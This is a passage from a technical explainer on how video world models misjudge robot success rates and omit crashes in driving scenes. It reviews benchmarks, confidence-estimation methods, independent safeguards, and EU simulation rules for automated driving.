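Both models underestimated the robot's success rate, Ctrl-World by an average of 63 percentage points and PiL-World by 12. The judges also marked the first obvious error in each video, such as an object that vanished, appeared suddenly or moved without proper contact. On average, this error came 41.5% of the way through Ctrl-World's videos and 70.1% of the way through PiL-World's, with an error-free video counted as 100%.

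In a different test, which Li and colleagues ran for DreamTrue, Ctrl-World overestimated success by only 5.4 points. That test differed from the PiL-World test in its robots, its tasks and the way the model received actions. The DreamTrue test used commands recorded in advance, whereas in the PiL-World test the policy chose each new action from the generated pictures, so a wrong picture could lead it to make a mistake it would not have made on the real robot. A model's optimism bias can therefore vary between tests, and a correction calculated in one kind of test may be wrong in another.

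### Teaching a model what failure looks like

An obvious remedy is to train the model on more failures. Robots produce them easily when nobody is steering them toward a goal, and PlayWorld trains on recordings of a robot interacting with objects on its own. PiL-World's training data included failed attempts by human operators, but Ma and colleagues don't separate the effect of those failures from that of their other changes.

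Li and colleagues had no recordings of the failures they wanted, so they took recorded actions, moved the point where the hand ends up, and had DreamTrue generate what would follow. They then trained it further to favor videos in which an automatic detector found fewer defects. Three people judged videos of 160 altered actions from 54 tasks without knowing which model had made each one. They found implausible contact between robot and object in 48.1% of DreamTrue's videos before the further training and 6.3% after it, which is only slightly better than the 7.5% for the best alternative, an older model called GE-Sim 2.0. The test actions were altered in the same way as the training actions, so other kinds of mistakes may be harder to show correctly.

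Videos with fewer visible defects can still show the wrong outcome, so Li and colleagues also compared outcomes. Four policies made 240 attempts in total at three two-armed tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a conventional simulator. DreamTrue and Ctrl-World then generated videos from the same commands, and people judged whether the videos showed success.

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in success rate | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
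| Failed runs shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successful runs shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |
| Net overestimate of success | 5.4 points | 0.4 points |

The reduction from 12.9 to 7.1 points compares two different models, so it doesn't measure the effect of the extra training. The correct outcomes came from a simulator, so the test doesn't show how either model compares with a real robot.

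DreamTrue showed success in 97 videos, but the robot actually failed in 12 of those cases, or about one in eight. It also showed failure in 11 cases where the robot succeeded. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so DreamTrue's net overestimate of the success rate is $(12 - 11)/240 \approx 0.4\%$.

The problem is worse for a policy that usually fails. If DreamTrue's error rates held for a policy that succeeds in 5 of 100 runs, the videos would show about four of the five real successes and about eight false ones, so about two-thirds of the apparent successes would be false.

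Simulated failures made up 10% of ProWorld's final training mixture. To create them, Wang and colleagues replayed successful grasps in a physics simulator with the hand slightly displaced, and kept the replays in which the object rose less than a set limit of at most 5 cm. In one example from the trained model, a gripper misses a banana and comes up empty. In another, the robot grips only one side of a cloth, and only that side folds.

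ProWorld also predicts where the robot's joints will be after each movement and passes this prediction to the policy. Some other systems, including PiL-World, treat the commanded position as the one the arm reached, which can hide a failure if something blocked the arm.

Wang and colleagues tested three policies on four real tasks, giving twelve success rates to compare. ProWorld's estimates correlated with the real rates at 0.95, compared with 0.67 for a small Cosmos 3 model and 0.33 for Ctrl-World. Part of that lead may come from adapting ProWorld to the test robot and its tasks, which Wang and colleagues don't describe doing for the other two models. Without the simulated failures, ProWorld's correlation was still 0.93.

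### What a high correlation can hide

The move from 0.93 to 0.95 looks trivial, but the success rates behind it changed noticeably. Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the twelve points. If $x$ is the real success rate in percent and $y$ is ProWorld's estimate, the lines are

$$y = 0.76x + 18.41 \quad\text{without failure data}$$

$$y = 0.82x + 10.53 \quad\text{with failure data}$$

| Real success rate | Estimate without failure data | Estimate with failure data |
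|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 34% | 27% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 90% | 87% | 84% |

Even the better version makes a policy that never succeeds appear to succeed about one time in ten, and it slightly underrates the best policies. Correlation doesn't register either error. It measures how closely the points follow a rising straight line, not whether that line is the correct one:

$$r = \frac{\text{cov}(x, y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}$$

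Like a ranking, $r$ doesn't change if you add the same amount to every estimate or multiply them all by a positive number. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and a model estimates 50%, 65% and 80%. The correlation is 1, even though the estimate for the worst policy is 30 points too high.

Optimism bias can produce exactly this pattern. If a model shows a share $f$ of all failures as successes, and a share $h$ of all successes correctly, its estimate will on average be

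$$y = f(1 - x) + hx = f + (h - f)x$$

with the rates written as fractions. This is a straight line, so the correlation can be perfect however many failures the model turns into successes, as long as $h$ is larger than $f$. Read this way, ProWorld's lines imply that it showed about 18% of failures as successes without the failure data and 11% with it. The real shares may differ, because an AI judge scored the videos and its own mistakes affect the estimates.

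The correlation is also uncertain because it is calculated from only twelve points. Wang and colleagues collected 200 real trials, or about 17 for each combination of policy and task. If the twelve points were independent, a correlation of 0.95 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.83 to 0.99, so the improvement in the correlation could easily be due to chance.

PiL-World's estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with real success rates across tasks and versions of the policy, even though they were too low on all three tasks in the comparison with Ctrl-World.

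These correlations are still useful to a team that has trained eight policies, can test only two on hardware, and needs to know which two are most promising. The evidence for this use is strong. RoboWorld generated 4,186 videos of eight policies, starting from images recorded in RoboArena, a large collection of real robot trials. Its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's ranking scores, and the order of the policies was almost the same. The comparison took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and would take proportionally less time on several.

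RoboWorld's scores, however, measure progress rather than success rates. To avoid blaming a policy for an object that vanished, Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4o rate progress from 0 to 5 and give credit for what the robot had achieved before the video went wrong. This raised the rank correlation to 0.970, from 0.922 when the judge could only answer "success" or "failure". Partial credit is a fair way to compare policies, but if the object disappears halfway to the shelf, nobody knows whether the robot would have dropped it.

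Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to place robots in settings such as a nuclear facility, a mine tunnel and an operating room. The scores from 746 such images had a correlation of 0.970 with the original RoboArena ranking, so the order of the policies hardly changed when the background did. They take this as a sign that the method could help test policies for dangerous places. But the RoboArena trials did not take place in mines or operating rooms, and a world model that ignored the new hazards altogether could produce the same result.

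Rare harms are the hardest case, because comparing success rates can't test a video model on an event that the real trials don't contain. Suppose two policies each complete a task 80% of the time, but one of them strikes a person's hand in one run out of 200. There is a 92% chance that 17 real trials of that policy include no strike. The real success rates and the correlation would look the same whether the video model always shows the strike or never does. A run with a strike might even count as a success if the robot finishes the task afterwards.

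Google DeepMind's work with Veo-Robotics, the simulator for two-armed robots described earlier, comes closer to a test of this kind. Its researchers looked for unsafe behavior in generated scenes, then saw the real robot behave unsafely in scenes staged with props. This is good evidence that a generated video can reveal a danger before anyone is exposed to it, but it does not show how many dangers the videos miss. To estimate that, researchers would also have to stage hazardous scenes in which the video showed the robot behaving safely, and count how often the real robot behaved unsafely.

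## Do driving models show the crash that is about to happen?

Two well-known research models, Vista and GEM, usually don't show the crash. In a November 2026 study, they were given scenes from 100 real accidents, half a second before impact, and showed the collision in about 10% of their videos. A third model, which had also been trained on accident videos, showed it in 86%. This failure to show crashes is similar to the optimism bias in robot models. The study did not test the systems that driving companies use, and those companies describe a different use for generated video.

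### What Waymo, Wayve and NVIDIA do with generated video

In February 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, announced a model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera images and matching data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers use it to simulate events that their cars rarely or never meet, such as a tornado or a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. They can also replay a recorded drive with a different action, for example to check whether the car could have safely gone ahead instead of yielding.

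The answer to that last question depends on whether the model would show a collision in cases where going ahead would have caused one. Waymo's announcement contains no figures on this. Genie 3 did poorly in STEVO-Bench, but Waymo has trained it further for driving, so that result may not apply.

The British company Wayve has built several such models. *GAIA-2* (2025) presents one that generates video for several cameras at once, simulating common and rare situations in British, American and German traffic. Its successor, GAIA-3, is meant for testing Wayve's driving AI. James (2025), in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports that early studies found simulated tests closely matched real driving, but gives no figure for how closely. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate such models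 for safety evaluation, which suggests that their validity for this purpose is still an open question.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) gives the most detail. It describes a closed-loop simulation in which a simulator called AlpaSim tracks the car and other road users, while the OmniDreams model generates the camera video half a second at a time. AlpaSim supplies a map of the lanes and a box for each vehicle and pedestrian.

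These boxes can make a policy look worse than it is when a pedestrian vanishes from the video, whereas without them it would look safer than it is. The simulator still has her box, so a policy that can't see her might drive into it. The boxes don't protect every test, though, because one variant of OmniDreams can animate an object that has no box, such as an animal that an engineer adds to the first frame. Only the video then shows where the animal is.

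NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs streets from real recordings. Across 501 scenes, four driving policies ranked in the same order by number of incidents in both simulators. NVIDIA overstates this result when it calls it direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world. The reference was another simulator, and the count covered only incidents within four metres of the recorded path. Three of the four policies were also the same program with four, two or one camera, and removing cameras should make a policy worse in any reasonable simulator.

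All of these uses are offline. None of the three companies describes a car on the road that generates videos of its options and picks the one that ends best. NVIDIA turned OmniDreams into a driving policy, which collided in 4.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.9% for a policy five times its size. But that policy outputs a path without generating any video. The accident study is about the other approach, in which the car uses generated videos to choose what to do.

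### Half a second before impact

Collections of driving video contain very few crashes. The dangerous moments they do contain almost always end well because the driver reacted in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that a model trained on such videos learns what happens after a dangerous moment only from cases that ended safely.

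To test this, the researchers took 100 dashcam videos of accidents involving the camera car. They started each model at four moments, from two seconds to half a second before the collision. The model received one picture and the car's actual path, but no information about how other road users would move. The researchers labeled each generated video by hand as "collision" or "no collision", without seeing which model had made it.

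They compared Vista and GEM with their own "neutral world model", which they trained on ordinary driving and on 6,194 clips of real crashes.

| Share of videos that show a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real accidents, 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Safe clips from the same dashcam collection | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Ordinary driving from nuScenes | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

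Vista and GEM did even worse when they started earlier. Their failures half a second before impact matter most, because little time is left for events to turn out differently.

The neutral world model was trained on different videos from the others, and its training also gives extra weight to errors in the parts of the picture that show other road users, much as ConsisDrive does for foreground objects. The researchers tested the effect of this weighting only on how closely vehicles follow a prescribed movement, so it is unclear how much of the 86% comes from the accident videos and how much from the weighting.

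### How the crash disappears

The researchers sorted the collision-free videos from the half-second test into four groups.

| How the video avoids the crash | Example | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The camera car leaves its given path | GEM stops the car before it reaches a crossing van | Failure to follow the action |
| The gap stops closing | The car ahead keeps pace with the camera car, or the whole scene freezes | Often physically possible |
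| The other road user changes speed or direction | The car ahead accelerates away | Usually physically possible |
| The other road user vanishes | The crossing van fades from view | Physics violation (object permanence) |

The first group was the largest for both Vista and GEM, and the first two groups together made up nearly two-thirds of each model's 100 scenes. The study shows each group's share only in a chart, but about a tenth of the videos showed the collision, so the last two groups together must make up roughly a quarter.

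Vanishing vehicles therefore explain at most about a quarter of the outcomes, and probably less. A check for impossible events would catch those videos but miss most of the others, in which a car slows down or keeps its distance. To catch these, an engineer would have to compare the camera car's movement with the commanded path. Videos in which a car accelerates away are even harder to catch, because real drivers sometimes do that.

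### What the 86% may owe to the test

The models start from a single picture, which doesn't show whether a car close ahead is standing still or driving at the same speed as the camera car. Vista and GEM were trained mostly on safe driving, while crashes made up 41% of the neutral world model's training samples. Some of the gap between 9% and 86% may therefore reflect differences in how the models fill in the missing motion.

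The low rate of false collisions shows that the new model doesn't predict a crash in every clip. However, the safe dashcam clips come from the earliest part of accident videos, before anything unusual happens. Near misses would be a harder test. The test also used only 50 safe clips, so the 8% false-collision rate represents four videos and has a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%.

The path may also have revealed the crash, because it came from the full recording and apparently continued for almost three seconds after the impact. If the car stopped abruptly in the recording, the path included that stop. A model trained on thousands of crashes could learn that such paths usually indicate a collision.

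Even a small rate of false collisions would be a problem for a car that relied on the videos while driving. At a rate of 1%, a car that checked its plan every half second would get 72 false collisions an hour.

### Choosing between two paths

The researchers next tested whether better videos lead to better choices. A model generates one four-second video for each possible path, and software estimates from the video how close the car comes to other road users. The path then receives the score

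$$R = S \times \frac{5T + 5P + 2C}{12}$$

$T$ is higher the longer the car keeps a safe distance, $P$ rewards appropriate progress, and $C$ rewards comfort. $S$ is 1 if the car never comes within half a metre of another road user. If it first does so after $t$ seconds, $S = t/8$, so a car that collides early loses nearly the whole score.

A missed collision distorts this score in two ways. It leaves $S$ at 1, and it changes what counts as appropriate progress, because $P$ is higher for slowing down only if the model's own video of continuing shows danger. Otherwise, $P$ is higher for driving on.

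In one example, a pedestrian dummy has started to cross the road. When the neutral world model generates a video of the car continuing, the car almost touches the dummy by the fifth frame, so continuing scores 0.06 and braking scores 0.98. With Vista, continuing scores 0.75 and braking scores 0.59, so the car would drive on.

The first test of these choices used 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. In each scene, two policies proposed different paths, one scoring above 0.9 out of 1 on the benchmark and the other below 0.2. Perfect choices would have averaged 0.959. Choices based on Vista's videos averaged 0.637, and those based on the neutral world model's videos averaged 0.783. These averages imply that Vista's videos led to the better path in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes and the neutral world model's in 77% to 82%, compared with 50% for random choice.

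The dummy was used in a second test, on a closed route in Wisconsin. A person drove an electric van while others pulled the dummy across the road on a cart. The researchers took ten frames from each of six trials, five from before the dummy started to cross and five from afterward. For each frame, the models had to choose between continuing and braking, and the driver's action counted as the right answer.

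| Right choices | Vista | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dummy starts to cross (continue) | 100% | 90% |
| After it starts to cross (brake) | 30% | 100% |

Vista's videos led to the right choice in only 9 of the 30 frames where braking was needed. In one video, the dummy stays at about the same distance however far the van drives. The new model's three errors were all choices to brake in the last frame before the dummy moved, which is much safer than failing to brake. This test also avoids the problem with the recorded path, because each model had to generate videos of both actions from the same picture.

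The test was small, with only two actions to choose from and 60 frames that are not independent because they come from six trials. The van was moving at about 2 to 4 metres per second, which is walking or jogging speed. The researchers calculated the choices later from the recordings, so the choices had no effect on the van. The neutral world model needs 23 seconds to generate one video, which is far too slow for traffic.

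The test also does not cover a pedestrian still hidden behind a parked van. In three trials the dummy came from behind a parked vehicle, but the correct answer was to continue until the dummy started to cross and only then to brake. A model that braked earlier because someone might step out would have lost points.

### Collisions that break the laws of motion

A model can show a collision and still get its effects wrong. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CrashTwin, a benchmark that reconstructs the 3D paths of two colliding vehicles from generated video and compares their motion in the quarter second before and after the impact.

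As in PVBench, one score measures how far the total momentum changes. CrashTwin divides the change by the sum of the vehicles' separate momenta:

$$J_p = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{p}^+ - \mathbf{p}^- \rVert}{\sum_i m_i \lVert \mathbf{v}_i^- \rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}^-$ and $\mathbf{p}^+$ are the total momentum before and after the impact, $m_i$ is the mass of vehicle $i$, and $\mathbf{v}_i^-$ is its velocity before the impact. Suppose two 1,500 kg cars, each travelling at 10 metres per second, collide head-on, so their total momentum is zero. If the video shows one car stopping and the other continuing at 10 metres per second, the total afterwards is 15,000 kg·m/s, and $J_p = 15{,}000/30{,}000 = 0.5$. A second score measures gains in kinetic energy, since a real collision uses some of that energy to heat and bend the metal.

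The errors can be easy to miss. In a Hailuo 2.3 clip, a truck suddenly lines up with the car it has hit and loses its sideways motion. In a Veo 3.1 clip, two vehicles almost stop on impact and then speed up again.

| Lower is better | Momentum change | Energy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reference videos | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Cosmos-Predict2, 14B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
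| Wan 2.1, 14B | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| SkyReel, 1.3B | 0.96 | 0.95 |

A video in which the vehicles never touch automatically gets 1.0 on both measures, so these scores don't show how badly the models handle collisions and may reflect missing crashes as much as wrong physics. If the videos with contact scored as well as the reference videos, the momentum scores would mean that about 54% of Cosmos-Predict2's videos and 94% of SkyReel's contained no contact. Under the same assumption, the energy scores would put those shares at 47% and 93%.

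The measurement also adds errors. In simulated crashes where the energy never rose, the reconstruction still showed an average gain of 0.21.

When Chen and colleagues trained the smaller Cosmos-Predict2 model further on crash videos, its momentum score improved from 0.89 to 0.65 and its energy score from 0.86 to 0.55 (lower is better). In one scene, the original model showed a van passing through another vehicle, while the retrained model showed the van pushing it aside. Better scores were expected, because the training directly penalized changes in momentum and energy. Like PhyGenesis, the method relies partly on crashes from the CARLA simulator.

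### Stopping on a slippery road

Whether a crash happens at all often depends on how quickly a car can stop. With a grip coefficient $\mu$ between tires and road, the shortest stopping distance from speed $v$ is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car needs about 12 metres on a dry road with $\mu = 0.8$ and 49 metres on ice with $\mu = 0.2$. A video of a car stopping within 12 metres on ice may look perfectly normal, but it hides a collision with anything that stands 20 or 40 metres ahead.

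In *VehDyn*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for these errors. They used CarSim, an engineering simulator that models tires and suspension, to calculate how a real car would move, and CARLA to render the images. The tests vary the vehicle, speed, maneuver, grip, location and lighting. Software then recovers the car's motion from each generated video and checks whether that motion is possible with the available grip and changes correctly when the conditions change.

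Most of the twelve models got the path roughly right but had more trouble with the response to changed conditions. The best model, DrivingWorld, reached 91.6% of the score that the correct videos received for dynamics, and nine of the twelve reached 78% or less. In Epona's videos, the car stayed within the available grip in 39% of the frames during a maneuver, compared with 90% in the correct videos.

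Visual quality was a poor guide to these results. LTX-Video 2.5 ranked first for visual quality but eighth for dynamics, while DrivingWorld ranked ninth for visual quality and first for dynamics. Like the other driving models, DrivingWorld received the car's path or position, which gave it an advantage over the general models, which received only a picture and a text description. But Vista, GEM and Epona had the same advantage and did worse.

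Cosmos-Dreams is the closest model in these benchmarks to a company's own driving simulator, since Wang and colleagues cite NVIDIA's OmniDreams report as its source. It came tenth overall, but it worked from a text description without the map and boxes that NVIDIA's simulator supplies, so the result doesn't show how well it performs in NVIDIA's own tests.

VehDyn has no other traffic and doesn't test whether a planner would make good choices based on the videos. According to Wang and colleagues, another 2026 benchmark, WorldLens, comes closer to testing this by scoring how well videos follow an action and how useful they are for later tasks.

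### How often each future should occur

A realistic video can still mislead if the model generates that kind of future too often. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that WorldLens and similar benchmarks can't detect this because they score each video separately. These frequencies are hard to check because each real scene happened only once and nobody knows how likely its outcome was.

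Their solution comes from weather forecasting. They take a real scene, have a model generate 16 possible futures, and measure something in each, such as the distance to the car ahead after four seconds. They then measure the same thing in the real recording. If the model has the odds right, the real value is just like another sample, so each of the 17 values is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest. The real value should therefore fall outside the range of all 16 generated ones in

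$$\frac{2}{17} \approx 11.8\%$$

of cases. This holds for every scene, whatever the true odds, so the researchers can combine the results from many scenes.

The researchers tested eleven models on 200 scenes of real driving. The real value fell outside the range in 28% of cases for the best model, Orbis 2, 51% for Vista, and 61% for the worst, DriveLaW-Video. In one scene, which they picked to illustrate the problem, the car ahead braked in reality but in none of Orbis 2's 16 videos. An engineer who watched those videos would conclude that braking was very unlikely.

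Generating more videos doesn't solve this, because they resemble one another too closely. For every model, two generated futures differed less from each other, on average, than a generated future differed from the real one. The same software measured the real and generated videos, and the real ones first went through the model's compression, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the result.

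Some models moved the camera car too far and others not far enough, so the errors don't always make driving look safer. But it is worrying that in scenes where the car ahead was already braking or standing still, five of the eleven models, including Vista, made the distance to that car clearly too large. On average, the real distance should rank in the middle of the generated ones, at 50%, but for Vista it ranked at about 31%. Only Wan2.1-VACE had an error of similar size in the other direction, with the real distance at about 60%.

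Vista also moved the camera car too little in this test, which resembles the most common way its videos avoided crashes in the accident study. The two results aren't fully comparable because Vista received only one picture and no path here, so its input didn't specify the car's speed. The scenes also come from ordinary driving, so they show that models get the odds of everyday events wrong but contain too little danger to show how often a model should generate a crash.

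## What would justify relying on generated video where people can be hurt?

Engineers would need to measure how often the model hides a real danger and have a safeguard that still works when that happens. Warnings from the model can help, but a missing warning is not evidence that the generated video is correct. EU rules on vehicle simulation require much of the relevant evidence, but the manufacturer proposes how accurate the simulation must be.

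### A confidence for each part of the picture

*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents C3, a method for estimating an action-conditioned video model's confidence in each small region of each frame. C3 adds a second network that takes the video network's internal activity and the robot's action as input. For each number in the compressed video codes, this network outputs a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the generated number lies within a chosen distance of the corresponding number from the real recording.

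During training, the recording supplies the answer: $y = 1$ if the number was close enough and $y = 0$ if it wasn't. One version of C3 learns by reducing the Brier score, a penalty that comes from weather forecasting:

$$(q - y)^2$$

This penalty is lowest on average when the confidence matches how often the region is accurate. If a region turns out accurate 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 gives an average penalty of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.30. Training the second network does not change the video network. Software then turns the confidences into a heatmap over the video, with doubtful areas in red.

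A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it generates 1,000 regions. It is 90% confident in 600 of them, but only 480 of those (80%) are accurate. It is 50% confident in the other 400, and 220 of those (55%) are accurate. The usual measure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{600}{1000}\,|0.80 - 0.90| + \tfrac{400}{1000}\,|0.55 - 0.50| = 0.08$$

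On 83 test recordings from DROID, a large collection of real robot runs, C3's calibration error was 0.07. Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 runs in a toy kitchen, which they made unfamiliar by adding new background objects, colored lighting, clutter, new things to grasp, or a towel or soft toy tied to the gripper. The error on these runs was about 0.10. In both tests, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence group was 0.17, so regions marked 90% certain could be right only 73% of the time.

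The heatmaps also marked some clear physics violations. In one video, the robot reaches for a pot and a green object appears in its gripper. In another, it picks up a carrot that wasn't there before. C3 showed both objects in red, along with areas hidden behind the robot's arm.

A well-calibrated model can still put its warnings in the wrong places. A model that is right in 80% of regions and assigns 80% confidence to every region has a calibration error of zero, but its heatmap is a single color. A better test is whether confidence falls where the error is large. Mei and colleagues built three versions of C3. For two of them, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 and −0.17, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. For the third, the correlation was positive, which is the wrong direction, and it reached −0.13 only when they limited the analysis to a narrower range of errors.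 The heatmap is therefore a weak guide to the size of the error. Generating several videos and measuring how much they differ did slightly better than the best version, with a correlation of 0.42 between disagreement and error, but it takes far more computing time.

The average can also hide mistakes about small objects. The pedestrian beside the parked van covers about 0.1% of the picture, so even if the model gave 100% confidence to empty road where she should be, the calibration error would rise by at most 0.001.

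Calibration can also change with how a model generates video. When Mei and colleagues used diffusion forcing, which gives different parts of a clip different amounts of noise, C3's confidence estimates became much too cautious and its calibration error rose to 0.33. A team that changes its generator would therefore have to measure calibration again.

### A reliability score during training

*HaWMPO* gives each generated chunk of eight frames a single score and uses it while a policy learns inside the video model. To create training examples, its developers had the model generate chunks from recorded robot actions. They then rated each chunk on four measures: how closely its visual features, its depth and its motion matched the real recording, and how good the picture looked. With each rating $q_m$ scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the hallucination score is

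$$h = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4} q_m$$

A network then learned to predict $h$ from the generated frames, the action and two earlier images, so it needs no recording of the real outcome during use. If $R$ is the reward for a chunk, the policy receives

$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha h)\,R$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls the size of the penalty, and the main experiments used a mild value of 0.3. At that setting, a chunk with a motion rating of zero and perfect ratings otherwise has $h = 0.25$ and keeps 92.5% of its reward. A chunk that fails on all four measures still keeps 70%. Because the policy learns by comparing rollouts, even a small reduction can change what it learns, but it may still learn to copy a false success.

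The score raised average success on simulated tasks from 60.9% to 63.7%. Success rose by 8.0 points on tasks that vary where objects are and by 2.6 points on tasks that vary the objects themselves, but fell by 2.4 points on tasks that vary the goal. With a stronger penalty ($\alpha = 1$), success on tasks that vary the goal rose by 2.2 points instead. On a real humanoid robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for *WoVR*, the earlier method it builds on, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

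The score detected hallucinations well in a small test. People labeled 18 of 50 simulated chunks as hallucinated. When a hallucinated chunk was paired with a sound one, the network gave the hallucinated chunk the worse score about 94% of the time. Judging the pairs by picture quality alone was right only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because the hallucinated chunk usually looked better.

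### Why a confident model can still be wrong

Both methods learn from similarity to recorded video, which does not test conservation. In the earlier pouring example, the water should reach 4.5 cm but the video shows 6 cm. This error changes a thin band of the picture, and almost everything else matches the recording. Neither method counts objects or measures volume, and *HaWMPO* describes its score as "a proxy rather than a guarantee of physical validity".

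Scoring a generated video by its similarity to a recording can also penalize a video that obeys physics. If a dropped spoon bounces left in the recording and right in the generated clip, the regions that differ count as wrong even though both bounces are possible. Low confidence can therefore mean either that the model is making an error or that more than one outcome is possible. A planner could sensibly slow down in both cases, but an engineer looking for physics violations would have to check which one applies.

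High confidence is more dangerous, because a model trained almost entirely on firm grips may assign it to a video in which a weak grip holds. According to Mei and colleagues, C3's theoretical guarantees "only hold within the training data distribution". A planner that searches for high scores may pick unusual actions that fall outside that distribution. The toy-kitchen tests are encouraging, but they changed the scene and the gripper's appearance and did not include deliberately spoiled actions.

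Measuring disagreement between videos has a similar weakness. *How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) presents S-QUBED, which estimates uncertainty for a text prompt. It writes ten versions of the prompt, each more specific than the original, and generates ten videos from each. It treats differences between the ten prompts as a sign that the original was vague, and differences between videos from the same prompt as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. But if the pedestrian vanishes in all 100 videos, the videos agree and the method reports little uncertainty.

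Warnings can still reduce risk. In the earlier example with 20 unsafe plans, a poor video model let 18 through because it didn't show the harm. If a confidence warning caught half of those, nine would remain. False warnings would also make the planner reject some safe plans.

Guo, Liang and colleagues found in *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026) that someone who tampers with a driving model's inputs can also make it add or drop objects.

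### Checking for collisions with real sensors

One safeguard is a separate program that ignores the generated video. It takes the planned path and the objects that the car's lidar, radar or cameras detect at that moment, and it overrides the plan if the car could no longer stop in time. For a car at speed $v$ that takes $t$ seconds to react and then brakes at a rate $a$, the stopping distance is

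$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 kilometres per hour, with half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 10 metres to stop. In the parked-van example, the pedestrian steps into the lane when the car is 18 metres away. The generated video may no longer show her, but the sensors can detect her as she comes out from behind the van, and the car can still stop in time.

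This check catches any false prediction of a clear path, as long as the sensors can detect the obstacle early enough. It works the same way whether the error came from a planner that uses generated video or from a policy that learned from false clips. It misses people the sensors can't see. If the pedestrian stepped out 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour, the car would hit her at about 17 kilometres per hour even if it braked as soon as it could. To cover that case, the check has to assume that somebody could step out from behind the van, and so limit the car to about 26 kilometres per hour as it approaches.

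For a robot arm, a collision check covers less, because the robot has to touch things to do its work. The program can keep the arm away from people and limit its force, but it won't detect a grip too weak to hold a pan of hot oil, because nothing collides until the pan falls.

Two safeguards are also less independent than they seem, because they can miss the same dangers. Suppose the video model leaves out 10% of dangers and the collision check misses 10%. If the misses are unrelated, only 1% of dangers get past both. But both can miss a pedestrian behind a van, because she is hidden in the views that the video model and the sensors work from.

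### Letting a simulator hold the facts

For simulated tests, engineers can store the scene in a conventional physics simulator and use the video model only to draw it, roughly as NVIDIA does with AlpaSim and OmniDreams. The positions in the simulator then determine whether a collision occurs, even if the video model leaves out a pedestrian.

This arrangement also makes many errors easy to find. Software can look for each pedestrian in the generated frames and discard a run if one is missing where she should be plainly visible. The same comparison can reveal duplicates, misplaced people and cars that change shape. Engineers who skip it may blame the policy for an error in the generated frames.

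The simulator can't supply facts it doesn't have, such as the position of an animal that appears only in the picture. Storing an object's position doesn't help if the simulator's physics is wrong. If it assumes dry-road grip on ice, the car will stop far too soon in both the simulation and the picture. Other road users can also behave too politely, because a script or another model controls them.

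Liquids and soft objects are harder. A particle simulation needs the right starting volume, container shape and viscosity, and even then the video model may draw a different liquid level from the one the simulator calculated. A robot policy that uses the video to decide when to stop pouring would then receive false information.

### Confirmation on real hardware

Trials with real machines can reveal errors that every simulation shares, including wrong grip, bad sensor data and a flawed policy. Their main weakness is that rare harms need many trials. If a robot completes $n$ independent trials without hurting anyone, the highest harm rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

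$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Twenty trials without harm would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of harm is below about 14% per trial. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without harm, all under conditions like those in which the machine will work. They might have to start again after updating the machine's control policy.

Testing the video model itself takes fewer trials. Google DeepMind's check with real props started from dangers that the videos had already revealed, so it could not measure how often the videos miss a danger. To measure that, engineers would also have to stage actions that really lead to harm and count how often the model shows them ending safely. If the model shows the harm in all of 59 independent scenes, engineers can say with 95% confidence that it misses the harm less than 5% of the time.

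The choice of test scenes matters. If a planner searches through many actions, the test should include the ones it would choose, since those are the most likely to look better than they are because of an error in the video. A low miss rate for cars that brake suddenly is weak evidence of a low miss rate for pedestrians who step out from behind vans. Some events are too dangerous or unusual to stage, and the case for relying on generated video remains weaker for these.

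### What EU law asks of a simulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the rules for approving automated driving systems in the EU. Its section on simulation used as evidence of safety applies to "any simulation model or virtual toolchain" and does not mention generative models, so a video world model would have to meet the same requirements as a conventional simulator.

The regulation calls for assessing five properties of a simulation: what it can do and the risks it carries, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. The result defines "the envelope in which the virtual tool can be used". Several of the detailed requirements fit video models well. The regulation doesn't spell out how to apply them to these models, but the right-hand column below suggests a natural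 way.

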